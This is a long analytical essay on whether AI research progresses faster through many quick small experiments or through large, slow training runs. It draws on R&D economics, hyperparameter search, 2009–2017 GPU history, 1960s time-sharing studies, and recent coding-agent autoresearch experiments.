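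In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) notes that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for 48% to 93% of total profits in the samples economists have studied. He compares research to throwing darts blindfolded at a board with 100 payoffs of very unequal size. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest on each board averaged about $335,000. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it paid to throw at least 100 darts. When a throw cost almost as much as the average payoff, the best number was between 15 and 40. At $4,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim, the equivalent of perfect research taste, would have thrown only 29 darts.

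Heavy tails can also favour large runs. The correlation r is an average over all ideas, most of which are unimportant. If small runs rank 999 ordinary ideas well but make the one great idea look mediocre, a laboratory could measure an r of 0.9 and still miss almost all the value. Advocates of large runs worry about this case.

But large runs alone don't solve that problem. If one idea in 1,000 matters and small runs don't help identify it, ten full-size runs on randomly chosen ideas have a 1% chance of including it. The argument for large runs therefore also depends on researchers being able to pick the promising ideas by some other means, such as theory, taste, or medium-sized runs.

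### Ten rounds of ten or one round of a hundred

Suppose now that trials are no longer independent and researchers can build on what they find. Each idea changes a model's performance by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, and successive improvements add up. A researcher who tries ten ideas and keeps the best gains 1.54 units on average. If she does this for ten rounds, each building on the last, she gains an average of 15.4 units. If she instead tries all hundred ideas in a single round and keeps the best, she gains an average of 2.51.

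This is the most favourable case for rounds, because improvements rarely add up in full. (In Shazeer's experience, good ideas fail to combine about half the time.) If each round's improvement is half the size of the previous round's, the ten rounds yield 3.1 units, only a little more than the single batch. If each improvement is less than about 39% of the previous one, building on earlier results yields less than drawing a hundred independent ideas. If results teach researchers nothing, both schedules amount to a hundred independent draws and yield the same 2.51.

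With the same number of trials, a researcher who works in rounds never has to do worse than one who runs a single batch, because she can always ignore the earlier results. But working in rounds takes longer. Ten rounds take 20 hours if the turnaround time is 2 hours, and more than a month if it is 78 hours. A long queue therefore does the most harm to researchers who use the results of one round to plan the next.

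The same model applies to the two laboratories. In 80 hours, a researcher in the first ran 40 tests in a row, while a researcher in the second ran two batches of 125. A single test gains 0.4 units on average, because the researcher discards the half of the ideas that make things worse. If improvements add up, the first researcher gains 16 units and the second 5.2. If the trials are independent, the first gets the best of 40 ideas, worth 2.16, and the second the best of 250, worth 2.82. The first researcher's possible advantage, 10.8 units, is much larger than the second's, 0.66.

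*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, builds this distinction into its measurements. Each participant has up to 40 hours of time on a single chip and runs one experiment at a time. The paper defines twice the research taste as reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, rather than with half the hardware. It explains that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

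### Successive halving

A laboratory can also use early results to decide which trials should get more compute. The standard method, successive halving, starts many training runs, gives each a little compute, drops the worse half, gives the rest more, and repeats until one run is left.

Jamieson and Talwalkar proposed successive halving in 2015 as a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training starts, such as how strongly the network adjusts its numbers after each mistake. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) built on this method. Its example keeps the best third at each step instead of the best half, and one unit of compute is one pass through the training data.

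| Step | Runs | Compute per run | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, so the laboratory examines 81 candidates with the compute needed to train just five to the end. This works because bad settings often perform noticeably worse early on, and the method uses most of its compute on the few candidates that are hard to tell apart.

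It fails if the candidate that would have won starts slowly. The laboratory can reliably tell two runs apart only when each run's current result differs from its final result by less than half the difference between the two final results. Reaching that point takes a lot of compute if training converges slowly or the candidates are nearly equal. In those cases the laboratory should start fewer runs and train them for longer, but it usually doesn't know in advance whether it is in one of them.

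Hyperband deals with this by trying several schedules. One starts 81 runs and drops them aggressively, others start 27, 9 and 6, and the last trains all 5 of its runs to the end. This takes about five times as much compute as a single schedule, but it protects against misleading early results. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the schedule that started 27 runs did best. Starting 81 was too aggressive and starting 5 was too cautious. Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well as the best schedule.

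Hyperband was also tested on larger image-recognition networks, using three sets of pictures. It found good settings more than 20 times faster than a random search that trained every candidate fully. On one set, photographs of house numbers, a rival method did better. Like Hyperband, that method stopped poor runs early, but it also used past results to choose which settings to try next.

Successive halving is limited because it uses results only to choose which runs to continue, not what to try next. *DEHB* (2021) notes that in a long enough search, Hyperband can fall behind methods that learn from earlier candidates, because it picks all its candidates at random. So the five steps in the table are a way to run one large batch with less compute, not five rounds of learning in the sense of premise 3.

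Successive halving also compares runs of the same network at different stages of training. Hyperband's results on these image networks therefore don't establish that researchers can use a small network to predict the behaviour of a large one.

### Nelson's parallel prototypes

Economists studied the choice between parallel and serial research long before it arose in AI. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, examined how the US Air Force should develop new weapons. Nelson concluded that it should run competing projects side by side in the early, cheap stages, when it is seeking a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. A laboratory choosing ideas for an expensive final training run faces similar conditions.

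His 1961 paper on the subject included a numerical example about a fighter aircraft, which Scherer later re-examined. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at the same time and then develop a good one, if there is one.

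With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36%, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by $2 million and saves seven months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
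| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at the same time | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at the same time | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at the same time | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Scherer added the strategy in the last row, which Nelson had left out. In it, the Air Force builds one prototype and starts another only if the first is poor. This strategy is the cheapest, because it often avoids the later prototypes, but also the slowest. On these figures it is the best choice only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. Parallel trials are the better choice when delay is expensive, as it is for a company racing its competitors.

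In this example, engineers don't learn from a failed prototype how to design a better one, so the serial strategy saves money only because it can stop early. Scherer found that without such learning, a few rounds are enough. When he modelled projects that each had a 1% chance of success, spreading them over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third and fourth period added little. He also concluded from his earlier work that learning from finished projects strengthens the case for working in series. The case for working in parallel is stronger when teams can learn from other projects running at the same time.

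Real projects often combine the two. According to Scherer, DuPont made 81 compounds in 1934 during the search that led to nylon, and took five into further experiments. The wartime atomic bomb project initially supported five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The favourite changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing a single method early would have been risky.

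### When each side is right

The parts can be combined into a rough version of Hanson's formula. Suppose that a researcher runs n trials per round, that the best of n ideas is worth E(n), that small runs correlate with full-size runs by r, and that each round takes a turnaround time of T hours. If improvements add up, progress per hour is

r × E(n) / T

Halving the turnaround time doubles progress, and so does doubling r. To double progress by adding trials alone, a researcher who runs ten trials per round would have to run almost 600. So as long as researchers learn from their results, faster results are worth much more than additional parallel trials, and the main reason to accept slower results is that they are more accurate.

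The formula also shows when a larger experiment is worth the wait. A 20-hour test that has a correlation of 0.9 with full-size runs is better than a 2-hour test with the same number of trials per round only if the shorter test's correlation is below 0.09. Advocates of small runs are therefore right about any kind of idea for which such runs are even moderately informative, provided that researchers can use the results.

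Advocates of large runs are right about ideas whose value doesn't show in small runs at all. For those, r is close to zero, and no number of small runs makes up for it. Progress then depends on how quickly a laboratory can complete a large run and how well its researchers choose what to put into it. A large machine is also better for jobs that run n times faster on n times as many chips, because it shortens their turnaround time.

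If results don't help researchers think of better ideas, turnaround time matters much less and the number of trials decides the outcome. The laboratory with more total compute then has the advantage, however its chips are arranged, as long as each trial fits on its machines. This advantage is larger when the value of trials is heavy-tailed, because the thousandth trial may still be valuable enough to justify all the others.

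## Graphics cards and large clusters in neural network research, 2009 to 2017

Several times between 2009 and 2017, researchers worked on much the same problem with a few graphics cards and, separately, with a large cluster. The two approaches can therefore be compared in a way that isn't possible for Moravec's slow decades. Graphics cards are cheap parts that people buy to play computer games. Their chips, called GPUs (graphics processing units), do many simple calculations at the same time, and training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations.

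Two papers began the shift to graphics cards. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford University used a graphics card to cut the training time of a network with 100 million adjustable numbers from several weeks to about a day. In 2010 Cireșan and colleagues used graphics cards to train large but otherwise old-fashioned networks, which set a record error rate of 0.35% for reading handwritten digits.

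### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's twelve graphics cards

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. Earlier networks of this kind had mostly learned simple features, such as edges. The team suspected this was partly because training was slow, which led researchers to use networks and pictures too small for more complex features to emerge.

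The team trained a network with a billion adjustable numbers on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines at Google with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each picture, which requires no labels. The researchers then looked for single units that reacted to faces, human bodies or cats. The best face unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, while calling every picture "not a face" would have scored 64.8%.

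They also gave the network labelled pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it sorted them into about 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. The same network reached 13.6% without the YouTube stage, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the unlabelled videos. The size of the cluster did not fully explain the results either, because rival methods that ran on the same 1,000 machines for three days reached at most 72.5% on faces.

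A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated some of these experiments at Stanford on three servers with four graphics cards each. They also trained a much larger network on 16 such servers.

| | Google | Stanford, 3 servers | Stanford, 16 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Adjustable numbers | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
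| Running time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Best unit for faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Best unit for bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Best unit for cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The Stanford team trained its network's layers in stages, whereas Google trained them all together, and the test pictures differed slightly, so small gaps in accuracy mean nothing. The team also didn't repeat the ImageNet test, but it clearly got a similar result from far less hardware. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's, although it's unclear which of the two Stanford systems the second figure covers.

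The largest network in the table did worse than the one a sixth of its size. Coates and colleagues had made such networks affordable and quick to train, but in this case they hadn't found a design or training method that benefited from the extra size.

### Why the graphics cards did well

Coates and colleagues had to adapt their network to make good use of the cheap graphics cards. Their first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards that could do more than a trillion. They then changed the network so that whole blocks of units took input from the same patch of the picture. This turned the calculation into multiplications of large, full tables of numbers, which GPUs do very efficiently, and the speed rose to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

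Slow links between machines were the other large factor. When several machines train copies of one network, they must keep exchanging corrections to its adjustable numbers. Coates and colleagues calculated that a single card could compute corrections for 250 million numbers in milliseconds per picture, but that copying those corrections to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. The cards would have been idle nearly all the time. Communication had also limited the Connection Machine that Moravec tried in 1992.

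Google's team reduced the traffic by connecting each unit to only a small patch of the picture. It ran five copies of the network, each spread over 169 machines, and the copies sent their corrections to a central store without waiting for one another. The Stanford team put four cards in each server, where they could exchange data quickly, and joined the servers with InfiniBand, a fast link used in supercomputing. The result was a small supercomputer built from cheap parts rather than a set of separate machines for separate researchers.

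A group that owns its cards can also start a run whenever it likes. This probably helped, but none of these papers records how long researchers waited for a machine, so nobody can separate the benefit of no queue from that of faster chips.

### AlexNet on two cards

The most influential result of the period came from cheap hardware rather than a large cluster. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest, which used 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost a few hundred dollars each, for five to six days, or at most 288 GPU-hours. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

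AlexNet and Google's network were both tested on about 10,000 ImageNet categories, though with slightly different splits of the pictures. Google's network, trained on a thousand machines, classified 19.2% of the pictures correctly. A slightly deeper version of AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards, classified 32.6% correctly. AlexNet used the better method, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture and so has far fewer numbers to learn. Google's team had given every position its own filters, hoping that the network would learn more that way.

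Advocates of large runs can also cite AlexNet, however. Its creators used a cheap machine for the largest run they could tolerate. With 60 million adjustable numbers, the network was large for its day, and they had to split it between two cards because it didn't fit in the memory of one. They expected faster cards and more data alone to improve the results.

### Architecture search, from 800 GPUs to one

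In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) automated the design of network architectures, the arrangements of a network's parts, at Google. A small neural network called the controller generated a design. The system trained a network of that design and measured its accuracy, and the controller used the score to improve the designs it generated next. Up to 800 networks trained at once, each on its own GPU. After 12,800 designs, the best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories.

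Sources differ on how long this took. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, or about 540,000 GPU-hours.

Zoph and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the search by looking for a small building block, called a cell, that they could stack to make a whole network. Their search used small images and ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. (Their footnote gives 2,000 GPU-hours, but that is the number of GPU-days.) The resulting network, NASNet, had an error rate of 2.65% on CIFAR-10. They then built a larger network from the same cell and trained it on the larger images of ImageNet, where its accuracy of 82.7% was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the best published human-designed network.

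Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, replaced the 500 GPUs with one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card. They had noticed that the earlier searches trained every candidate from scratch, measured its accuracy and then threw away everything it had learned. Their method, ENAS, puts all the candidates into one large network, in which each candidate is a different path. The search then alternates between two steps:

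1. It trains the shared numbers on the pictures, using paths that the controller picks.
2. It freezes those numbers, scores many candidate paths without further training, and uses the scores to improve the controller.

At the end of the search, the researchers score a few candidates and fully train only the best one. The search for cells took 11.5 hours and led to an error rate of 2.89%, slightly worse than NASNet's. Pham and colleagues estimated that NASNet had needed 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, roughly 3,000 times as many as ENAS. The next year, Dong and Yang (2019) reached 2.82% in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*.

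Google's 16,000 cores in the first pair trained one network, whereas the 800 GPUs in this pair trained 800 separate small ones, which did not need fast links. Although the search used a lot of compute in total, it consisted of many small trials of the kind that advocates of fast iteration recommend, and most of that compute turned out to be unnecessary.

Later work cast doubt on how much the learned search strategy contributed. Li (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking designs at random and stopping poor ones early did at least as well as ENAS on both of the standard tasks. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) offers the explanation that the ENAS controller retained no meaningful information about the designs it produced. Pham and colleagues had reported a large advantage over random choice, 3.54% error against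 6.77% without an extra training trick, but they compared ENAS with a single random pair of cells, not with the best of many. The advantage may be real on harder problems, since Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found substantial gains over random search on some large image tasks.

### What the large runs contributed

The Stanford reproduction and ENAS each drew heavily on an earlier, expensive experiment, and some of the same people worked on both the original and the cheaper version. Coates and colleagues adopted the design of Google's network and its method of testing single units, and they thanked Le for helping them reproduce the results. Andrew Ng co-wrote both the Google and Stanford papers, as well as the 2009 paper on graphics cards. Zoph, Le and Jeff Dean of Google co-wrote ENAS.

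Later teams also knew from the large runs that success was possible, so they could keep fixing a program until it worked. Without a known result to repeat, they couldn't have told whether a failure on a small machine was due to the idea or the machine. They could also build on the set of designs that Zoph and colleagues had decided to search. Random designs built from Zoph and colleagues' cells did only slightly worse than the ones their controller chose, which suggests that most of the value lay in that set. Pham and colleagues searched for similar cells.

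Results obtained with many GPUs can also mislead other researchers about how much hardware they need. In *The compute and data moats are dead*, Stephen Merity, a language model researcher writing as Smerity, describes how Zoph and Le's paper beat his own results in predicting text. He became convinced that he needed a similar number of GPUs, went from one to 40, and lost months, partly to making them run together. Then he made a small improvement to some tutorial code and beat all the earlier results within hours on a single modest GPU.

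Figures in Pham and colleagues' paper support him. They are perplexity scores, which are lower when a model predicts the next word better. The architecture found by Zoph and Le's search scored 62.4. After researchers carefully tuned its settings, a standard design from the 1990s scored 59.5 with less than half as many adjustable numbers. ENAS scored 55.8.

Smerity cites both the Stanford reproduction and ENAS to support a rule of thumb that a job needing a cluster one year will run on a consumer machine the next. He admits that this is too optimistic, and that very large experiments often produce insights that later, cheaper methods depend on. His rule describes how quickly a known result becomes cheap to reproduce, but not how a laboratory can find a new one.

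### Sutskever's email

Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, later wrote the email that credits 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He sent it on 12 June 2017, under the subject "Bi-weekly updates", to Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and a third person whose name is blacked out. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public after Musk sued OpenAI.

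In the email, Sutskever wrote that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster could help only with that, so an academic laboratory could compete with Google. But researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs to run a single experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. He concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

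The 95% figure comes from a request for ten times as many GPUs within two months, not from a measurement. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people, and that massive clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role". He may have changed his mind because the technology had changed, but a month after the request he wrote in another email that OpenAI was now limited by the number of smart people trying out ideas.

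His history is also slightly oversimplified, because clusters could speed up a single experiment before 2017, though inefficiently. In 2012, Google trained single networks on a thousand machines, and its software could train a modest speech model in less than a tenth of the time one GPU needed. His broader point is better supported, since two GPUs were enough to win the ImageNet contest that year.

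In the July email, Sutskever also wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that researchers can't keep all the details of a longer experiment in their heads and improve on it, and that they make the model bigger if training takes less time. On this account, researchers use faster hardware to run larger experiments, so the wait for a result doesn't get shorter. AlexNet's training time of five to six days was slightly below his range, and Google's three days was well below it.

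He gave two examples of large-scale computing in that email. Facebook had trained a single network on 256 GPUs, and a Google project had used about a hundred times the typical amount of compute to optimise an architecture, which normally takes up a lot of researchers' time. But an architecture search consists of many separate experiments, and a month earlier he had called that use of compute much less useful.

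He has since shifted his emphasis again. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode, he describes a move "from the age of scaling to the age of research". According to the news site CTech, he dates the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025 and thinks progress now needs fundamentally new ideas.

### Training one network on 256 GPUs

Facebook's *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) describes the technical change behind the email. To train one network on many chips, the researchers gave each chip a complete copy of it. At every step, they split a batch of pictures among the chips, and each chip calculated changes to the network's adjustable numbers from its share. The chips then averaged these changes over fast links and applied the result to every copy.

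More chips require bigger batches, because a chip with only a few pictures finishes quickly and then waits for the others. The original recipe for ResNet-50, a standard image network, used batches of 256 pictures, while Facebook used 8,192. Training goes through the pictures a fixed number of times, so making the batch 32 times as large cut the number of steps from 450,000 to about 14,000, and with so few steps the network learned badly. The researchers fixed this by making each change to the network 32 times as large, in proportion to the batch, and by starting with smaller changes until the training had settled down.

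With these changes, 256 GPUs trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour, compared with 29 hours on eight GPUs, without losing accuracy. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) uses these figures to explain scaling efficiency, which is the speed-up divided by the increase in the number of machines, here 29/32, or about 91%. Facebook used 256 GPU-hours instead of 232 and got its result 28 hours sooner. A few months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) described the same training on 1,024 GPUs in 15 minutes, at slightly lower accuracy.

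A laboratory with 256 linked GPUs could now spend 29 hours either training 32 versions of a network side by side, on eight GPUs each, or training 29 versions one after another on all 256, using each result to plan the next. In the earlier model, where improvements from different ideas add up, training one version at a time gains 11.6 units on average, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32 trained side by side.

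Training a large network had thus become a job that could use a whole machine, and for such jobs queueing theory favours one large machine over many small ones. Small networks gain less. Coates and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adding GPUs hardly sped up their smaller networks. The companies that owned the most hardware also rationed it internally. Sutskever guessed that the Google Brain team had around 100,000 GPUs to OpenAI's 600, and he had heard that Brain's jobs could use up the quotas of researchers at DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory.

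### Missing failures

People remember the Stanford reproduction, AlexNet and ENAS because they succeeded. Nobody knows how many other groups bought a few graphics cards in those years and achieved nothing, since such groups had little reason to publish. Smerity's months with 40 GPUs would probably be unknown if he hadn't succeeded afterwards.

Pham and colleagues' table of rival methods with published results on CIFAR-10 provides a partial record of architecture search. It leaves out results that used an extra training trick, and for searches over whole networks it gives only the best version of each.

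| Method | What it searched for | GPU-days | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search | whole network | 16,800–22,400 | 3.65% |
| Q-learning | whole network | 80–100 | 6.92% |
| Network transformation | whole network | 10 | 5.70% |
| SMASH | whole network | 1.5 | 4.03% |
| ENAS | whole network | 0.32 | 3.87% |
| NASNet | cells | 1,350–1,800 | 3.41% |
| Hierarchical search | cells | 300 | 3.63% |
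| Progressive search | cells | 150 | 3.63% |
| Q-learning | cells | 96 | 3.60% |
| ENAS | cells | 0.45 | 3.54% |

In each group, the search that used the most compute has the lowest error rate, and two of the lower-compute searches for whole networks did much worse. Judging low-compute searches by ENAS alone would therefore overrate them. But among the searches for cells, compute varied by a factor of several thousand while error rates differed by at most 0.22 percentage points. The choice of what to search for seems to have mattered more than the amount of compute. This comparison covers only published searches, and some of the later methods benefited from earlier ones.

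Large runs that had little influence are just as easy to forget. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), Ni, Pearce and colleagues trained a network with 15 billion parameters at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories whose supercomputers Moravec had envied. They trained it for eight days on 98 GPU machines, using about 99 million pictures, and reported only encouraging preliminary results. The network was 250 times the size of AlexNet but is far less well known.

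A fair comparison would count every attempt on cheap hardware and on large clusters, and what each one cost. Nobody did this for 2009 to 2017. Recent contests in which everyone trains on the same small budget come closer.

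## Experiments that vary waiting time or the number of machines

Historical accounts tend to omit failures, but experimenters count the results of everyone who takes part. They decide who has to wait or who gets extra machines, keep the task the same, and compare the results. Researchers did this with programmers in the 1960s and, more recently, with AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and choose the next step on their own.

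In the 1960s most programmers worked by batch processing. They handed in a program, an operator ran it along with other people's, and the results came back hours later. The new alternative was time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have sole use of it. Time-sharing needed more expensive equipment, and critics also thought instant access would make programmers lazy and careless.

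### Programmers and the two-hour wait

Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, compared interactive debugging with debugging in which results came back after a delay. Twelve programmers, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote and debugged two programs. One program worked out equations that a user typed in, and the other found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Six programmers debugged the algebra program interactively and the maze program with a delay, and the other six did the reverse. For the delayed runs, they gave written instructions to a member of staff and waited two hours for the results. Most of the programmers complained about the wait, although it was shorter than at most computer centres.

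In a second experiment, nine trainees worked on two easier programs. In the batch condition, they had to leave the system after every attempted run, but they usually waited only minutes to get back on.

| Program | Hours to debug, interactive | Hours to debug, batch | Computer time, interactive | Computer time, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 seconds | 907 seconds |
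| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290 seconds | 875 seconds |

The hours include the time spent waiting. Interactive access saved the experienced programmers 15.7 hours on the algebra program, about the length of eight waits, and 8.3 hours on the maze, about the length of four. The waits alone could therefore explain the difference, and Sackman and colleagues thought it might disappear as the delay approached zero. But the trainees lost about four hours per program to waits of only a few minutes each, so interruptions may take up more time than the wait itself. Sackman and colleagues suggested that people who can use the machine whenever they need it don't have to keep recalling the details of the problem.

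The experienced programmers used 40% more computer time on the algebra program when they worked interactively, and 20% more on the maze. They may have been trying things out on the machine instead of thinking them through. If so, it was worthwhile, since six extra minutes of computer time saved almost 16 hours of a programmer's time. But the difference in computer time wasn't statistically significant, and the trainees used far less computer time when they worked interactively. Lampson (1967) objected that the computer-time results for the experienced programmers depended critically on the quirks of the system.

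Differences between people were much larger than the effect of the delay. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The blog Shape of Code describes how this ratio became famous despite wide uncertainty in the measurements. The ratio also includes differences in working conditions, because only some of the programmers had to wait and they didn't all use the same programming language.

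The result for the algebra program depends on one programmer, who took 170 hours. That programmer must have been in the batch group, because the interactive group's times averaged 34.5 hours and varied too little to include such a value. Without that programmer, the batch average falls from 50.2 hours to about 26, which is lower than the interactive average. The maze result depends less on one person. Leaving out the slowest programmer on the maze program, who took 26 hours, lowers the batch average only from 12.3 hours to 9.6, still more than twice the interactive average. Sackman and colleagues found a clearly significant advantage for interactive work only after reducing the weight of extreme times and correcting for how fast each person wrote code.

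Later studies gave mixed results. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) summarised an experiment in which 415 US Air Force Academy cadets solved twelve class problems on the same computer in the same language. The cadets took equally long with time-sharing and batch processing, and those using batch processing needed fewer runs. Batch processing was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, while time-sharing was better for skilled users with open-ended problems, which are more like research. The cadets preferred time-sharing even though it didn't make them faster, so researchers' enthusiasm for instant access is weak evidence that it speeds up their work.

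*Time-sharing and batch-processing* reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with professionals who used computers to solve problems rather than to write programs. Both systems cost the same to use, but the time-sharing users performed much better. Quick access led them to do better work instead of stopping once they matched the batch users, which would probably have cost less.

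Even delays of seconds can affect how people work. Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues (1969), in *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving*, delayed a computer's responses by about 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 seconds. They subtracted the waiting time from the time each task took. On the simplest task, bending a line on a screen to fit between two curves, the remaining time fell as the delays grew, because people planned their next command while they waited. On more realistic tasks the remaining time rose, which suggests that long delays were distracting. The only participants were the four researchers themselves, who knew which delay to expect.

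### Karpathy's loop on one GPU and on sixteen

An AI agent can stop while an experiment runs and later resume from its written log, so waiting delays its work but probably does little to disrupt its concentration. Experiments on agents therefore come closer than experiments on people to isolating how extra machines affect the search for good ideas.

In 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, a small set of files that lets a coding agent improve a program for training a language model. The agent repeats four steps:

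1. It edits the training program.
2. It trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits that the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
4. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and reverts it otherwise.

Every run lasts five minutes, so any change that fits more useful training steps into that time improves the score. Halving the amount of text per step helped for this reason, while much deeper networks crashed or had too little time to learn.

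SkyPilot, whose makers sell tooling for running jobs on many machines, gave this task to a single agent with 16 GPUs. In about eight hours, the agent submitted roughly 910 experiments, about 700 of which produced valid results, and the loss fell from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot estimated that one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss, nine times as long.

But SkyPilot only simulated the one-GPU search. One GPU completes about ten experiments an hour, so 700 experiments would take 70 hours. The ninefold speed-up therefore looks like little more than the ratio of the two setups' experiments per hour, and it doesn't show how many experiments an agent with one GPU would have needed.

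Red Hat let an agent run autoresearch on one GPU for about a day, using a platform that the company sells. The agent kept 29 of its 198 changes.

| | SkyPilot, 16 GPUs | SkyPilot, one GPU (simulated) | Red Hat, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours | 72 hours | about 24 hours |
| GPU-hours | 128 | 72 | about 24 |
| Starting loss | 1.003 | 1.003 | 0.995 |
| Best loss | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

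Red Hat's agent reached a lower loss in a third of the simulated time, although it had a slightly better starting point and different software, and each company reports only one run. In the earlier model, where improvements add up, 700 experiments in waves of 12 achieve as much as about 240 experiments done one at a time, which one GPU can run in 24 hours. The close match is partly luck, but both comparisons suggest that 16 GPUs made the search about three times as fast, rather than nine times.

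By SkyPilot's own figures, the faster search used 128 GPU-hours, while one GPU would have used 72. At about $2 an hour, the extra 56 GPU-hours cost a little over $100 and saved 64 hours of waiting. Many laboratories would gladly pay that, but they might hesitate if each experiment needed a thousand GPUs.

### From single steps to grids

The agent also searched differently with more machines. An agent with one GPU tries one change and checks the result before trying another. With 16 GPUs, it ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, often as a grid. For example, three values of one setting and four of another give 12 combinations, which can all run at once. A grid can show that two changes work well only together, while an agent that tests them separately might reject both.

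SkyPilot's best example is network width. The agent tested six widths at once, performance improved with width up to a point, and the agent chose the best one. SkyPilot argues that an agent with one GPU might have tried one slightly wider network, got no improvement and tried something else. That is plausible, but nobody ran the comparison. Red Hat's agent also found a way to widen part of its network while testing one change at a time.

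| Phase | Submitted experiments | What the agent tested | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | basic training settings | 0.022 |
| 2 | 200–420 | width of the network | 0.004 |
| 3 | 420–560 | settings for the wider network | 0.002 |
| 4 | 560–700 | details of how the network adjusts its numbers | 0.001 |
| 5 | 700–910 | combinations of the remaining settings | almost none |

The first 200 experiments, less than a quarter of the total, produced about three quarters of the improvement. SkyPilot calls the wider network the biggest single jump, worth more than all the earlier tuning of settings, but by its own figures the first phase gained more than five times as much as the wider network did. The wider network may still have produced the largest gain of any one change.

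Part of the improvement may also come from hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, which fitted about 9% more training steps into five minutes. The same program scored about 0.005 lower on an H200. If the starting measurement came from an H100 and the best one from an H200, the faster chip accounts for about a sixth of the total improvement.

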